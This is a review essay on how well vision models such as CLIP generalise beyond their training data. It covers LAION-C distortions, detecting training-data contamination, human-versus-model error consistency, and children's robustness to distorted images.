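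They used these classifiers to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the de-duplicated LAION. They trained CLIP on the natural images alone and compared it with versions trained on other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets.

| Training set, 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
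|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million of them replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP did as well as before on natural images, but on most of the rendition test sets its accuracy was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on random LAION images. This ratio changed little between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP then generalises from photographs to renditions only about as well as ImageNet-trained models do.

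Strict filtering removed much more than drawings. At the 98 per cent threshold, the classifiers left about 64 per cent of LAION unassigned, and any of those images might have helped. But adding only renditions restored the lost accuracy in the two mixed training sets, so the loss probably came mostly from the missing renditions. The remaining 17.8 per cent may be slightly too high, because up to 2 per cent of the "natural" images could be something else. Photographs also helped a little with renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

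These results are compatible with those of 2023. The team applied the new classifiers to the earlier experiment's most heavily pruned training set and found that at least 6.4 per cent of the images were renditions, compared with 7.9 per cent before pruning. The pruning had removed the close matches to the test images but left most of the renditions. CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore comes mostly from having renditions in its training data, and little of it depends on near-copies of the test images.

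This leaves CLIP just as useful for recognising drawings, but it weakens the case for expecting similar accuracy under a kind of shift that its training data lack.

### LAION-C: corruptions that the web should lack

If web data contain all the ordinary corruptions, a new test needs unusual ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six artificial distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
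- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short, bent strokes.
- Glitched displaces parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard alternately lightens and darkens the squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with figures such as circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

The researchers applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models, and they tested the general-purpose systems GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000 images.

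They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw 600 distorted images, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Students earned a small bonus for good performance. The practice rounds used different distortions so that students could not adapt to the ones in the test.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model | ViT-H before fine-tuning | ViT-H after |
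|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The best models scored close to the best people on the first three distortions and well above them on the other three. Averaged over all six, the best single model, from the EVA family, scored 67.5 per cent, against 55.2 for the best people and 47.0 for the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2, and newer models have since replaced both. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2 per cent combines the results of different people, each the best of perhaps six.

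The best models were at least as accurate as people, but they made different mistakes. Li and colleagues compared the mistakes using error consistency, which is 1 for perfect agreement. They report values between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in the text but 0.15 to 0.45 in the figure caption. Both ranges are similar to what earlier work found for older models, so the gains in accuracy had not made the models' errors more human-like. However, only one person saw each image, so the experiment couldn't measure how often two people make mistakes on the same distorted images, which would be the natural comparison.

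At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object. Some models still name it correctly, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the small parts of the background that are visible. If so, a higher score on this distortion indicates a less human-like way of recognising objects.

### What the fine-tuning check shows

A low score on a badly distorted picture is uninformative if the distortion has destroyed the object. To check whether the objects could still be recognised, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a large network pretrained on web images, and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six LAION-C distortions. These pictures came from ImageNet's training set and the test pictures came from its validation set, so the model could not memorise the answers. The last two columns of the table give its accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

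The improvement after extra training shows that the distorted pictures still contain usable information about the object. The clearest case is vertical lines at the highest intensity, where accuracy rose from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent. The improvement also shows how much a model gains when a distortion becomes familiar. On Mosaic, ViT-H went from well below the best person to far above, but there is no reason to think it became better at handling unfamiliar pictures. A future model might score 80 per cent on Mosaic because it generalises better or just because it was trained on mosaics.

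The size of the gain on Stickers is uncertain. The summary figures are 24.6 per cent before training and 67.4 after, a gain of about 43 points, but the paper's results for the five intensities average 45.4 before and 61.0 after, a gain of about 16. The results for Geometric shapes before training also conflict with the summary.

Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound that no ordinary model could be expected to reach. But in their results, another CLIP-based model scored 98.6 per cent on Luminance checkerboard without this fine-tuning, above the fine-tuned model's 97.8.

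### Is a hard test a new one?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. One comes from searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, which easily turned up similar pictures. This is good evidence that those corruptions are no longer new to the models, but it does not show that LAION-C's distortions are absent from the web. The code for LAION-C's Glitched distortion, for example, was inspired by a public program for making glitched pictures.

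They also compared the two collections with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure developed for judging generated images. A network turns each image into a list of features, and the distance compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of those features in two collections:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. A strength of this evidence is that it doesn't depend on any model's accuracy. But FID compares whole collections and is insensitive to rare images. If one LAION picture in a thousand were a photo mosaic, a model would have about 400,000 mosaics to learn from, yet LAION's averages would hardly change. The nearest-neighbour search from the first CLIP experiment would be a more direct check.

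The remaining evidence is how difficult the test is for models. Web-trained models score highly on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C and much lower on LAION-C. Li and colleagues reason that if a model solves a test almost perfectly, either the model generalises very well or the test is not strictly out-of-distribution. If the same models score much lower on another test, that test is probably further from their training data.

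A test can also be hard for reasons other than being new to the model. A photograph blurred until nothing is recognisable is hard even for a model trained on blur. The distortions in LAION-C were chosen to challenge current models, and their intensities were adjusted until either people or a standard model did no better than chance at the highest level. Part of the difference in difficulty between LAION-C and ImageNet-C therefore reflects these choices and would exist even if both tests were equally new.

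The same reasoning makes success on LAION-C ambiguous. Li and colleagues call the best models' results reassuring evidence of progress on unexpected inputs. But by their own argument, a near-perfect score of 98.6 per cent on Luminance checkerboard means either that the model generalises extremely well or that the distortion is not so new to it. Strong lighting contrasts are common in photographs, so the second explanation is plausible.

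A test can be familiar to a model because of how the model was trained, as well as which images it was trained on. Li and colleagues suggest that models may do well on Stickers and Geometric shapes because of masked image modelling, which trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of each training image. The EVA model with the highest listed scores on these two distortions was trained this way, so it had trained on many partly hidden images, though possibly none covered in stickers.

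The evidence that LAION-C is new to the models is strongest for Mosaic and Vertical lines, where initial scores were modest and fine-tuning produced large gains. Such gains suggest that the models had little earlier training on similar images.

Making corruptions new to the model also makes them less realistic. For example, no hospital scanner or roadside camera replaces parts of its picture with tiny photographs of other things. Li and colleagues accept that corruptions may have to be highly artificial to be new, and offer the test as a proxy for unseen challenges. Its scores are relevant to practical use only if models that perform well on strange artificial pictures also tend to perform well on strange real ones.

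The paper's closest evidence is a comparison of 40 models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C. The two tests ordered roughly 83 per cent of pairs of models in the same way (Kendall's τ = 0.66). But ImageNet-C's corruptions are also computer-generated, so the comparison does not show that LAION-C predicts accuracy at a new hospital.

LAION-C is public, so it too will eventually stop being new to models. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis. Keeping test items secret, as the ARC-AGI series does with some of its tasks, can delay this loss of novelty.

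### Models whose training data are secret

Both CLIP experiments were possible because LAION is public. The developers of many leading models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer overlap with the test from a model's behaviour.

One approach, membership inference, estimates whether an example was in the training data from the probability the model assigns it. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that these signals can be weak in modern language models because examples from inside and outside the training data produce similar values. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, audited models on medical image questions and found that some detectors failed when checked against controls. They advise against relying on Min-K%++, a well-known membership score, without an external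 baseline.

Altering the test questions works better for finding memorised ones. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to change the detail that determines the answer. A speed-limit sign might change from 35 to 45 while the rest of the scene stays much the same. A model that reads the sign should still answer correctly, but one that has memorised the original answer will tend to repeat it.

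Park and colleagues tested the method on models that they had trained on the test questions. Before this training, one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 62 per cent on the original questions and 78 per cent on the altered ones, which were easier. After three rounds of training on the originals, it scored 99 per cent on them and 56 per cent on the altered ones. The method needs only the model's answers, and in their main comparison it detected every contaminated model, while the other detectors missed some. The signal was much weaker when they mixed the test questions with 665,000 other training examples and trained the model on the mixture once. That model scored only 1.8 points lower on the altered questions than on the originals, while a clean model scored 4.3 points higher.

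This method checks for memorised test items. CLIP's advantage on renditions came mostly from other renditions in its training data, and a model that has learned from millions of drawings should handle an altered drawing well. It would pass this check even though drawings were no longer new to it.

Something similar happens with text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched all the later-stage data and a 1 per cent sample of the initial data. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76 per cent of those in CodeForces, a harder one. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the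 duplicates.

They then measured the effect on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo's data. They wrote new versions of half the problems and mixed them into the training data at their estimated natural rate, four versions of each problem per 10,000 training examples. In all three models tested, accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. Holding back some of a test's items therefore does not keep them new to a model if its training data contain close variants of the other items.

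For models with secret training data, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control test from the same field alongside the main one. If a model improves on the main test but not on the control, its gain is probably narrow. The control has to be well chosen. The one they used for MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored close to chance, so the lack of improvement on it was weak evidence of a narrow gain. A gain on both tests is also hard to interpret. When they trained Olmo on duplicates of MBPP problems, its accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, rose from 55 to 67 per cent. That could reflect a broader gain in programming skill, or the two tests may be alike.

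Anyone with access to a model's training data can search it directly for test items, but the search has to be thorough. Olmo's developers publish their training data and had filtered it for test items, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error.

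## Comparing people and models on the same altered images

The students who took the LAION-C test recognised 47 per cent of its distorted pictures on average. The figure would have been different with other people, more practice or a longer look at each picture, so whether a model has reached human level depends on how the researchers collected the human scores. A 2020 study trained five people for two months, while a 2021 study showed 90 people each picture for a fifth of a second.

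### Five people who trained for ImageNet

Claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet first appeared in 2015, but the comparison put people at a disadvantage. The 1,000 categories include 118 breeds of dog, and hardly anyone can name that many or knows which categories are on the list. The usual scoring also accepts only one answer per picture. One photograph labelled "picket fence" shows a groom in front of the fence, and the answer "groom" counts as wrong.

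Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues addressed both problems in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 pictures, and marked each one right or wrong. They found that about 18 per cent of the ImageNet pictures had more than one right answer. Five of the researchers trained on 3,000 other ImageNet pictures. They gave extra practice to terriers, monkeys and insects, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and took advice from a dog show judge. Each of the five then labelled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, in random order over 28 days.

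| Labeller or model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram pictures | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

On ImageNet, the best models were about as accurate as the people. On ImageNetV2, even the least accurate person beat the best model, because the models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points and no person's fell by as much as one. With 1,000 pictures per set, each percentage is uncertain by a point or two, so people's accuracy may have fallen slightly more than measured, but a drop as large as the models' would have been noticeable.

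The earlier finding was that most of the models' drop on ImageNetV2 comes from harder pictures. The human results show that whatever makes those pictures harder for models hardly affects trained people. They also show that equal accuracy on the two sets is possible, which no model had achieved.

People's mistakes were concentrated among animals, especially dogs. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99 per cent on both sets, while the best network scored 95 per cent on ImageNet and 89 per cent on ImageNetV2. Much of the apparent parity on ImageNet therefore came from the models being better at identifying animal species, which few people would count as robustness.

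The five people who took this test also helped write the answer key. A, B and C had reviewed the test pictures earlier and waited six months before training to try to forget them. D and E had never seen the pictures and did about as well as the others, so the result can't be due to memory. But all five worked from the same guide, and at the end they reviewed their own new answers. Shared conventions about borderline cases may have raised their scores a little. Shankar and colleagues don't regard the scores as an upper limit, and suspect that longer training would raise them.

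### A fifth of a second per picture

The results from five experts working for weeks show what people can do with effort, whereas the 2021 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues measured quick recognition by people without specialist training. It used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane, so participants didn't need to know dog breeds. To compare people with models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the researchers averaged the probabilities each model gave to the finer categories within each broad one.

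Each participant sat in a darkened room, 107 centimetres from a calibrated screen. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, which is a pattern of noise that interrupts further processing of the picture. The participant then clicked on a category. Beforehand, everyone practised on 320 undistorted pictures with feedback. Good performance earned a bonus of up to 15 euros.

The short exposure and the mask were meant to make the comparison fair. Most of the networks are feedforward, meaning information passes through them once, from input to output. The brain also sends signals back to earlier stages, and the mask limits how much those signals can help. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe their human scores as feedforward performance and note that people might do better with more time. Later experiments on viewing time have tested this.

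The researchers used 17 sets of altered pictures. In twelve, the alteration has an adjustable strength or is either on or off. These include noise, low contrast, rotation, false colour, low-pass filtering (which removes fine detail) and high-pass filtering (which removes coarse structure). The other five sets are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

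The study used a few people per image set and had each person do many trials. Four people worked on each of the twelve adjustable sets, completing at least 1,120 trials each, and five to ten people worked on each of the other sets. In total, 90 people completed 85,120 trials. Everyone assigned to a set saw the same pictures, which was necessary for checking whether people and models fail on the same ones. The group had not done this in an earlier study.

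### Accuracy caught up

Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models. ResNet-50, trained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, got 55.9 per cent of the altered pictures right on average, and AlexNet got 43.4. A vision transformer (a newer type of network that divides the picture into patches) trained on 14 million pictures scored 73.3 per cent, above the human average. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures, reached 82.9 per cent and beat people by a wide margin.

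The amount of training data made the largest difference. In a statistical model of the 52 scores, a large training set clearly affected accuracy, while transformers had no significant overall advantage over convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50. Better labels did not seem to be the reason, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images relabelled with CLIP's answers was no more robust than an ordinary one.

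These figures support the claim that the models match the accuracy of people who saw each image for a fifth of a second, on the 17 sets tested. They don't show that the models could handle alterations missing from their training data. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have trained on many of the stranger distortions, but likely to have trained on greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

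Five of the 52 models had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with small alterations chosen to mislead it as much as possible. This training makes networks resistant to such alterations. But the stronger it was, the more vulnerable the networks became to ordinary distortions, although researchers had hoped it would make their vision more like people's. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 per cent. Averaged over all 17 sets, accuracy was 54.5 per cent with no adversarial training and 50.1 per cent with the strongest. On the cue-conflict pictures, however, stronger training made the networks follow shape more and texture less, which is closer to what people do.

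### Agreement beyond chance

Error consistency, κ, discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. For two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and unrelated errors, that agreement is

p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and if they actually agree on a share p_obs of the pictures, κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Suppose two observers each get 95 per cent of 1,000 pictures right. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If they agree on 93 per cent of the pictures, then κ = (0.93 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.025/0.095, or about 0.26. Each observer makes 50 errors, and 15 of these fall on the same pictures, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Each also gets 35 pictures wrong that the other gets right, so the 93 per cent agreement overstates how similar their errors are.

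Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ with a model in which one observer copies the other on some of the pictures. The second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the pictures and responds independently on the rest, with the same accuracy. The two agree on every copied picture and agree by chance on the others, so p_obs = c + (1 − c)p_exp, and the formula for κ then gives κ = c. A κ of 0.26 therefore corresponds to copying on about a quarter of the pictures.

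### The errors stayed different

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 and applied it to sixteen standard ImageNet networks. They found κ close to zero between networks and people on edge drawings and cue-conflict pictures. On these two image types and on silhouettes, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, and a network's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how human its errors were.

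The 2021 experiment extended the comparison to newer models and many more distortions. The table shows some of its results, with accuracy and κ averaged over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
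| BiT ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

The average κ between two people was about 0.39, according to a later paper that uses the same data. CLIP came closest to this but was still well short. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate model, yet its κ was about the same as AlexNet's. The model with the strongest adversarial training had a κ as high as much more accurate models did.

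The average hides a split among the 17 sets. On twelve, the models had become more accurate than people, and the more accurate models' errors were no more human-like than those of the other models. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and low-pass filtering), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL models agreed with people more than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done.

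Most models still resembled one another. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two convolutional networks with different designs, had κ between 0.56 and 0.74 on the five fixed alterations. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. Consistent with this, ResNet-50 agreed less with a version of itself trained on repainted pictures than with VGG-16. On edge drawings, κ was 0.10 for the retrained version and 0.68 for VGG-16, although on silhouettes the two values were nearly the same.

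### When the two accuracies differ

A low κ is partly a consequence of arithmetic when one observer is more accurate than the other. If a person gets 70 per cent of the pictures right and a model gets 90, they must disagree on at least 20 per cent, even if the person also fails on every picture that defeats the model. In general, the highest possible value is

κ_max = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (1 − p_exp).

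| Model's accuracy (person at 70%) | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Klein and colleagues point out that many of the comparisons in the 2021 data involve large differences in accuracy. People differ less from one another in accuracy, so κ between two people can reach higher values. Differences in accuracy alone could therefore explain some of the gap between human–human and human–model agreement.

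A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Geirhos and colleagues also report the squared difference in accuracy between each model and the participants, averaged over conditions. For CLIP it is 0.023, or a typical difference of about 15 points. For a person at 70 per cent and a model at 85, the highest possible κ is 0.58, about twice CLIP's score and well above the 0.39 between people. For Noisy Student, the typical difference is 20 points and the highest possible κ is about 0.41, which may have lowered its score considerably.

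The limit on κ may also explain part of the difference between the twelve sets and the five. Where people are more accurate than models, improving a model's accuracy narrows the gap and raises the highest possible κ. Once models have overtaken people, further gains widen the gap and lower that maximum. The same improvement could therefore make a model look more human on sketches and less human on noise, without any change in how it recognises objects.

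### How precise the comparison is

The 2021 paper gives each κ as a single number. Klein and colleagues add confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They draw trials at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate κ. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the values form the interval.

The intervals are wide because κ depends on a small number of informative pictures. If two observers are each 95 per cent accurate on the 160 pictures in the silhouette set, each makes eight errors, and every additional shared error raises κ by 0.13. At 75 per cent accuracy, one more shared error would raise it by only 0.03. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 trials, which is roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021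 study. Small samples from very accurate observers also tend to underestimate κ, because it is zero whenever either observer makes no errors.

The 2021 study averages over many conditions and people, so its intervals are narrow enough for its main conclusion to hold: people agree with one another more than any model agrees with them. The ranking of the models is less certain, because each model's interval overlaps with those of its neighbours. The resampled rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.88 with the original one, so about 94 per cent of pairs of models kept their order. Klein and colleagues write 88 per cent, but τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Widely separated models can therefore be told apart, but the difference between 0.237 and 0.252 in the table above is too small to conclude much from.

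Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour, uses the same data. CLIP again ranked first for error consistency, but the uncertainty intervals were wide enough that any of the other top ten models could have been second. The intervals are approximate because the models' individual answers were not available and Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.

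They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials from each observer and choosing pictures on which accuracy is about 75 per cent, and no higher than 90. Neither collecting more trials from the same four people nor resampling their trials would show how much other people differ from those four. Another way to get more information from each trial is to use controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed to make two models disagree.

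### Grading distortions by their effect on people

Averaging over distortion strengths is also a problem because the levels have no common scale across distortions. For people, the third level of blur may be trivial and the third level of noise nearly impossible. ImageNet-C corrects for this by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's, but that makes one old network the standard of difficulty.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use people as the standard instead. They took the 2021 data and compared human accuracy in each of 65 conditions (one distortion at one strength) with accuracy on undistorted pictures. Their score is

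Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u,

where l_d and l_u are the average logits of human accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, and s_u is the standard deviation of the undistorted logits. Suppose that people average 95 per cent on clear pictures, a logit of 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that reduces their accuracy to 80 per cent, a logit of 1.39, scores about −3.1, and one that reduces it to 50 per cent scores −5.9. On this scale, a particular level of high-pass filtering can count as equal to a particular level of blur, although the pictures look nothing alike.

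The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance and no longer tended to get the same pictures right, so there was no human pattern of errors for a model to match. Xu and colleagues exclude these conditions and argue that earlier studies that included them may have drawn unsound conclusions. The 2021 study had already excluded conditions with average human accuracy below 20 per cent.

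They also measure misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong label for pictures they both got wrong. κ does not capture this. With mild distortions, people often chose the same wrong answer, which suggests that the altered picture resembled something else. With severe distortions, their wrong answers diverged. The two measures differed at very low contrast, where people failed on much the same pictures but guessed different labels.

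For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided by the agreement between people in the same condition. The results depended on severity:

- With mild distortions, convolutional networks and vision-language models matched people's errors better than vision transformers did.
- With severe ones, vision transformers and vision-language models did about equally well, and both were ahead of convolutional networks.

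(The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its results, abstract and discussion agree with this account.) No model came close to the level of agreement between people in either range.

Differences in accuracy may explain part of the reversal. Vision transformers are often more accurate than people on mildly distorted pictures, and convolutional networks are often much less accurate than people on severely distorted ones, so in each range the group that scored worst may also have had a low upper limit on κ. Accuracy can't easily explain the whole result, because convolutional networks also very rarely chose the same wrong labels as people in severe conditions, and this measure counts only pictures that both got wrong. The architecture may not be responsible, because the families also differ in their training data, and Xu and colleagues leave open which of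 the two matters.

The vision-language models in this comparison are several versions of CLIP, which dates from 2021, and a similar model called BLIP. Their lead is therefore not evidence about current multimodal systems, which are much larger and can reason in text before they answer.

Xu and colleagues' scale measures how difficult a distortion is for people, not how new it is to a model, even though they call it a spectrum of out-of-distribution conditions. It is most useful for comparing errors at the same level of difficulty.

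### Does the training objective matter?

If training data and architecture usually vary together, an experiment has to hold both constant to find out what makes errors more human. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* while varying the training objective. A discriminative model learns only P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. A generative model also learns P(X), how likely each image is to occur. Some researchers have argued that generative learning is closer to human vision, but the generative models they tested usually also differed from the discriminative ones in size and training data.

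The new experiment relies on the identity

log P(X,Y) = log P(Y|X) + log P(X).

An ordinary classifier produces a score f_y(x) for each label y and converts the scores into P(Y|X). The same scores can also define a probability for the image, proportional to the sum of exp f_y(x) over all labels, so a single network can learn both P(Y|X), the discriminative term, and the probability of the image, the generative term. The researchers trained eleven networks with α ranging from 0 to 1, giving the generative term a weight of α and the discriminative term a weight of 1 − α.

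They compared the networks with people on six kinds of task, and a mixture matched people most closely on each. The best α was about 0.3 for relying on the parts of a picture that people had marked as informative, about 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. On altered photographs of the kind used in 2021, κ with people peaked at around 0.5 to 0.6.

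The poor results at α = 1 are unsurprising on tasks that require a label, because a purely generative network of this kind never learns to assign one. The comparison between α = 0 and the mixtures is more informative. With the same architecture and data, adding some generative training improved the match to people. For κ in particular, the exact position of the peak is doubtful, because Klein and colleagues found it hard to separate similar models on data of this size.

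The mixtures also relied more on shape. On cue-conflict pictures, the best of them followed shape in close to 70 per cent of cases, well above ResNet-50 but below the figure of about 96 per cent for people. Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the generative term, since a network can often identify an object from a patch of texture but has to represent its overall form to judge whether the whole picture is plausible. Their networks still had lower κ than large image generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on far more data, including text.

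Low-pass filtering the input to a discriminative model may be a simpler way to get some of the same gains. According to Chang Ortega and colleagues, Wolff and others reported earlier in 2026 that this filtering reproduces part of the advantage generative models had shown in shape use and in agreement with people. The filter removes fine detail without changing the training objective, so some of the human-like behaviour credited to generative training may come from relying less on texture.

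## What human robustness consists of

Comparisons between models and people use human recognition as the standard, but researchers disagree about what explains it. People may recognise a blurred cow because they have seen many blurred things, because of how the brain processes any picture, or because they have time to work out what it is. Each explanation suggests a different way to reproduce this ability in a model, and a model that matches people's score may have only some of their abilities.

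### People have no training set to search

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a training distribution. A model has one, even if its developer keeps it secret. Xu and colleagues point out that people have no finite and controlled training distribution, because they learn from a lifetime of varied experience. Researchers have searched CLIP's training data for close matches to test pictures, but nobody can search an adult's past in the same way.

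Whether an event is new to someone depends on how it is described, so even a complete record of their life would not settle the question. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Madan, 2024) opens with the airline pilot who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after geese had disabled both engines. His only training for landing on water was a classroom discussion more than 40 years earlier. The event was new to him as a water landing, but it also involved judging speed and height and handling an aircraft, which he had done for most of his life. Similarly, few people have seen a photograph of a dog with a third of its pixels turned black or white, but most have looked at a dog through falling snow.

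Xu and colleagues grade distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy. This method does not require a human training distribution, but it cannot show whether people find a distortion easy because they have encountered something like it before.

### What children recognise by the age of five

If robustness comes from accumulated exposure, young children should be much less robust than adults. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) tested this with 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, in 23,474 trials. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the participant pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. One group saw pictures with up to 35 per cent of the pixels turned black or white. Another saw pictures with "eidolon" distortions and was told they had been left out in the rain.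 A third saw cue-conflict pictures, which combine one object's shape with another's texture.

The youngest children, aged four to six, were less accurate than adults even on clear pictures. They did nearly as well as adults on airplanes but recognised only 36 per cent of clear pictures of clocks, against 97 per cent for adults. Relative to their accuracy on clear pictures, however, they lost about as much as adults to noise and only slightly more than adults to eidolon distortions. They also did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet.

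This result depends partly on measuring robustness relative to accuracy on clear pictures. Suppose a child's accuracy falls from 60 per cent on clear pictures to 45 on noisy ones, and an adult's from 96 to 72. Both keep three quarters of their accuracy, though the child loses 15 points and the adult 24. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio can mislead, since someone who guesses at random does equally badly on both kinds of picture and so counts as perfectly robust. In absolute terms, accuracy on distorted pictures rose with age, mostly between the youngest group and the seven- to nine-year-olds. Huber and colleagues attribute most of this rise to learning more categories, because the youngest did badly on some categories and almost as well as adults on others.

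They also estimated how much children have seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, or about 254 million in total. Counting every fixation as a new picture would exaggerate how many different pictures the child has seen, because the scene often hardly changes. A preprint of the study by Huber and colleagues (2022) gives smaller counts, and the table compares these with counts for five networks. For people, the lower count is based on a new picture roughly every eight seconds and the higher one on a new picture roughly every second. For networks, the lower count is the number of different training pictures, and the higher one includes repeats.

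| Observer | Lower count | Higher count | Cue-conflict answers that follow shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | 10.6 million | 84.8 million | 88% |
| Adolescents aged 13–15 | 32 million | 259 million | 93% |
| Adults | 84 million | 675 million | 97% |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 million | 95 million | 8% |
| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 115 million | 26% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | 57% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | 56% |
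| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 45% |

(The published shape and texture figures for SWAG add up to 110 per cent, so one of them must be a misprint.)

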